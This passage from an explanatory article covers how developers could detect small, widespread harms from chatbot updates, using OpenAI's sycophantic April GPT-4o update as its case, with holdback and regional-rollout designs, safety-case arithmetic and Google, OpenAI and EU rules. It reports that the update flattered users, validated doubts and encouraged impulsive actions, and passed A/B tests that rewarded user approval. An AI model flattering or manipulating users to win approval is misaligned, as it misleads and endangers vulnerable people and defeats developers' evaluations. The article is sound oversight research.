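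OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

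An A/B test is the right kind of comparison for finding out what a new version changes. OpenAI's test failed because it measured user approval, which the update had trained the model to win. Ratings of Claude conversations suggest that users may approve of a conversation that has misled them. Testing the update on ten times as many people would probably have made OpenAI even more confident about releasing it.

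OpenAI's monitoring after release detected the increase in sycophancy quickly because it was sudden and many users could see it. Nobody would have complained about a half-point lean in answers about rents. People might also have missed the same increase in sycophancy if OpenAI had spread it over five updates.

Restoring the previous version removed only the problems that the April update had introduced. In OpenAI's tests that October, clinicians judged that the latest GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. Neither account of the April update includes an estimate of how many people it harmed.

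### Designs that could detect a small shared shift

To detect a lean that nobody complains about, a developer could keep a *holdback group* of randomly chosen users on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. Researchers would then ask both groups the same questions. If opinions on rents have a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 39,000 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference.

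They can reduce this number by also asking people before the release. If people's answers before and after the release have a correlation of 0.8, the first answer accounts for 64% of the variance in the second, and about 14,000 people in each group are enough. If only one person in ten responds, the company would have to invite 140,000 people per group, a tiny part of ChatGPT's user base.

The holdback has to last long enough for effects to build up. In the earlier example of a weekly push that eventually adds up to 2 points, a two-week test would measure only 0.38 points.

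Keeping the group on one version through several updates also helps. Suppose five updates in a row each add 0.1 points of lean. Detecting any one of them would take about 980,000 answers per group. After all five, a group still on the original version would differ from everyone else by half a point, which would take about 39,000 answers per group to detect. But these users also miss every improvement, and a developer could hardly justify keeping people on a version it knew reinforced delusions.

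Holdback groups miss effects that spread between people. A user on the old version still reads posts that friends wrote with the new one, so the two groups become more alike and the measured difference is too small. Facebook's voting experiment had the same problem.

One solution is to release the model to whole regions in a random order. The regions then count as the independent observations, however many users each one has. Suppose 20 regions get the model early and 20 get it late, and each region's average opinion drifts between surveys with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The smallest shift that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

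*2.8 × 0.5 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.44 points*

More regions would lower this figure, but more users per region would hardly change it.

Repeated surveys can also show which users are changing. Morrin suggests asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue, then asking later how they slept. If researchers link the answers to usage records from a random rollout, they can see whether the new version affects lonely or sleepless users differently from others.

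Morrin also proposes supervised experiments with different levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a worrying conversation. Many models end the conversation abruptly when a user mentions suicide, but research on crisis lines suggests that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery.

All these designs compare one version of a chatbot with another. If both versions lean the same way, researchers will find no difference, however large the holdback group is. To detect that lean, they would need to include a deliberately balanced version or people who don't use a chatbot.

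### Consent, privacy and outside researchers

A company can give a new model to all its users without asking them, but if it gives the model to only half and compares the two groups' political opinions or hospital records, it learns things that users never agreed to reveal. Researchers should ask for consent before linking such data, but asking affects who takes part. A man who believes that his neighbours are watching him is unlikely to sign a form that lets strangers read his conversations. Random assignment among the people who agree still gives a fair comparison, but the result may not apply to people like him.

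Records of severe outcomes are also hard to anonymise because such outcomes are rare. A town, an age and the date of a psychiatric admission may be enough to identify someone. Morrin recommends using as little data as possible, keeping names separate from transcripts and analysing both in secure research environments.

Outside researchers would make the results more credible. For example, the company could assign versions at random and share only which version each participant used and for how long. Hospitals or a survey firm would supply the outcomes, and an independent team would link the two sets of data according to a plan published in advance. The company would never see anyone's medical records, nor the team the conversations. The team could then tell whether outcomes differed between versions, but it would need users to donate their transcripts to learn which replies were responsible.

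Outsiders without such data can still send prompts to a chatbot and grade the answers. Cha points out that these audits usually test a model with no memory of the user, so they can miss what happens to someone after a chatbot has adapted to them over months. Asking users to report harm is an alternative, but Cha argues that people from marginalised groups would have to do more of the reporting and give up more of their privacy.

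### A safety case, claim by claim

Consider the imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day. Its developer wants to argue that a new version's bad replies to people in acute crises will cause fewer than 40 severe outcomes a year, and that its answers on contested issues will shift average opinion by less than half a point. A safety case would need something like these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
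|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 conversations is with someone in an acute crisis | Classifier counts that clinicians have checked | Needs monitoring |
| The model gives a bad reply in at most 1% of those conversations | Replayed and simulated conversations | Testing supports it for similar conversations |
| At most 1 in 1,000 of those bad replies causes severe harm | Follow-up of the people who received them | Assumption |
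| Acceptable replies add no severe harm | Outcomes under the new and old versions | Assumption, though monitoring can limit the error |
| Answers lean no further than the old version's | Thousands of graded answers | Testing supports it |
| The lean moves the average user by less than half a point | Surveys of a holdback group | Needs monitoring |
| The shift does not keep growing or spread widely | Long holdbacks and regional rollouts | Assumption at first, then monitoring |
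| The developer would notice a failure and reverse it in time | Past incidents and rehearsals | Needs monitoring |
| Harm on this scale is acceptable | None | Value judgement |

The first three claims are the factors from the earlier formula for harm. Multiplying them gives 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1 severe outcomes a day, or about 37 a year. If the developer has 95% confidence in each bound, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, so confidence in the product may be only 85%. Raising that to 95% would require about 98.3% confidence in each bound, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 4.1.

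The claim about how often a bad reply causes severe harm is the hardest to support. Suppose 2% of people in an acute crisis will be in hospital within a few weeks whatever the chatbot writes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%, researchers would have to follow about 315,000 people who received a bad reply and as many who received a good one. At 100 bad replies a day, the first group would take more than eight years to collect. No responsible developer would speed this up by deliberately giving bad replies to people in crisis. Without this evidence, the upper limit on severe harms would be the number of bad replies, 36,500 a year instead of 37.

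The developer could instead compare all severe outcomes under the two versions, which would include harm from acceptable replies. Suppose ten million users are split evenly between the versions for three months, and 1 in 1,000 people have a severe crisis in a normal year. Each group would have about 1,250 crises. If the two counts were equal, the developer could rule out an increase of more than about 7% with 95% confidence. Across 1.2 billion users, a 7% increase would be about 20,000 extra crises every three months. If the developer learned of only 5% of the crises, it could only rule out an increase of more than almost 90,000.

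This bound is far weaker than 37 a year, but it depends on fewer assumptions. If a developer published both, readers could see how much of the lower figure rests on judgement rather than evidence.

Even if testing shows that a new version leans no further than the old one, the new version may still lean too far. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that OpenAI can reverse an obvious failure within days, but weak evidence that a developer would notice one that develops slowly.

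A safety case should also specify in advance which results would stop the rollout. Before their vaccine trial began, Heyse and colleagues calculated how their stopping rules would perform. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering them, while one that raised the risk sixfold was almost certain to. A chatbot developer could calculate the same two probabilities for each stage of a release. Without rules set in advance, it would have to decide what counts as a warning after seeing the results, when it has a commercial reason to continue.

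### What company frameworks and EU rules require

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google may not release such a model to the public until an internal body has reviewed a safety case and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google may update the safety case based on monitoring after release. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

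The threshold covers misuse, where somebody uses the model to manipulate others. An accidental bias or a habit of flattery would not clearly fall under it, even if the model had a billion users. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, which is close to the right comparison for a claim about population effects. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way about a bias that their models share, each could conclude that its own contribution was small.

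*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, says the new version is an improvement but objects that it still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited external accountability. Google can measure manipulation directly. Google DeepMind (2026) describes studies that randomly assign people to an AI with explicit steering, an AI without it, or a comparison group without AI. The researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after, as well as their behaviour.

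OpenAI's commitments since the April update deal more directly with accidental harm. It said it would treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. After release, it also tracks how models reply in such conversations. These commitments concern the quality of replies, so OpenAI could meet all of them without learning what happened to the users.

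In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. Developers who sign must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce any they find unacceptable. This could cover an accidental effect on users' mental health, if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk.

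The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two further commitments, under which developers use what they learn from monitoring after release in their risk analysis and have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip the outside evaluation if no qualified evaluator is available, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on benchmark results. Benchmark results would be a weak reason to skip an outside evaluation of a model's behaviour, since OpenAI's offline tests showed little wrong with the April update.

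These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, a duty that developers generally don't have outside the EU. But a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and a hospital that admits a man who has hardly slept for a week may never ask whether he was using a chatbot.
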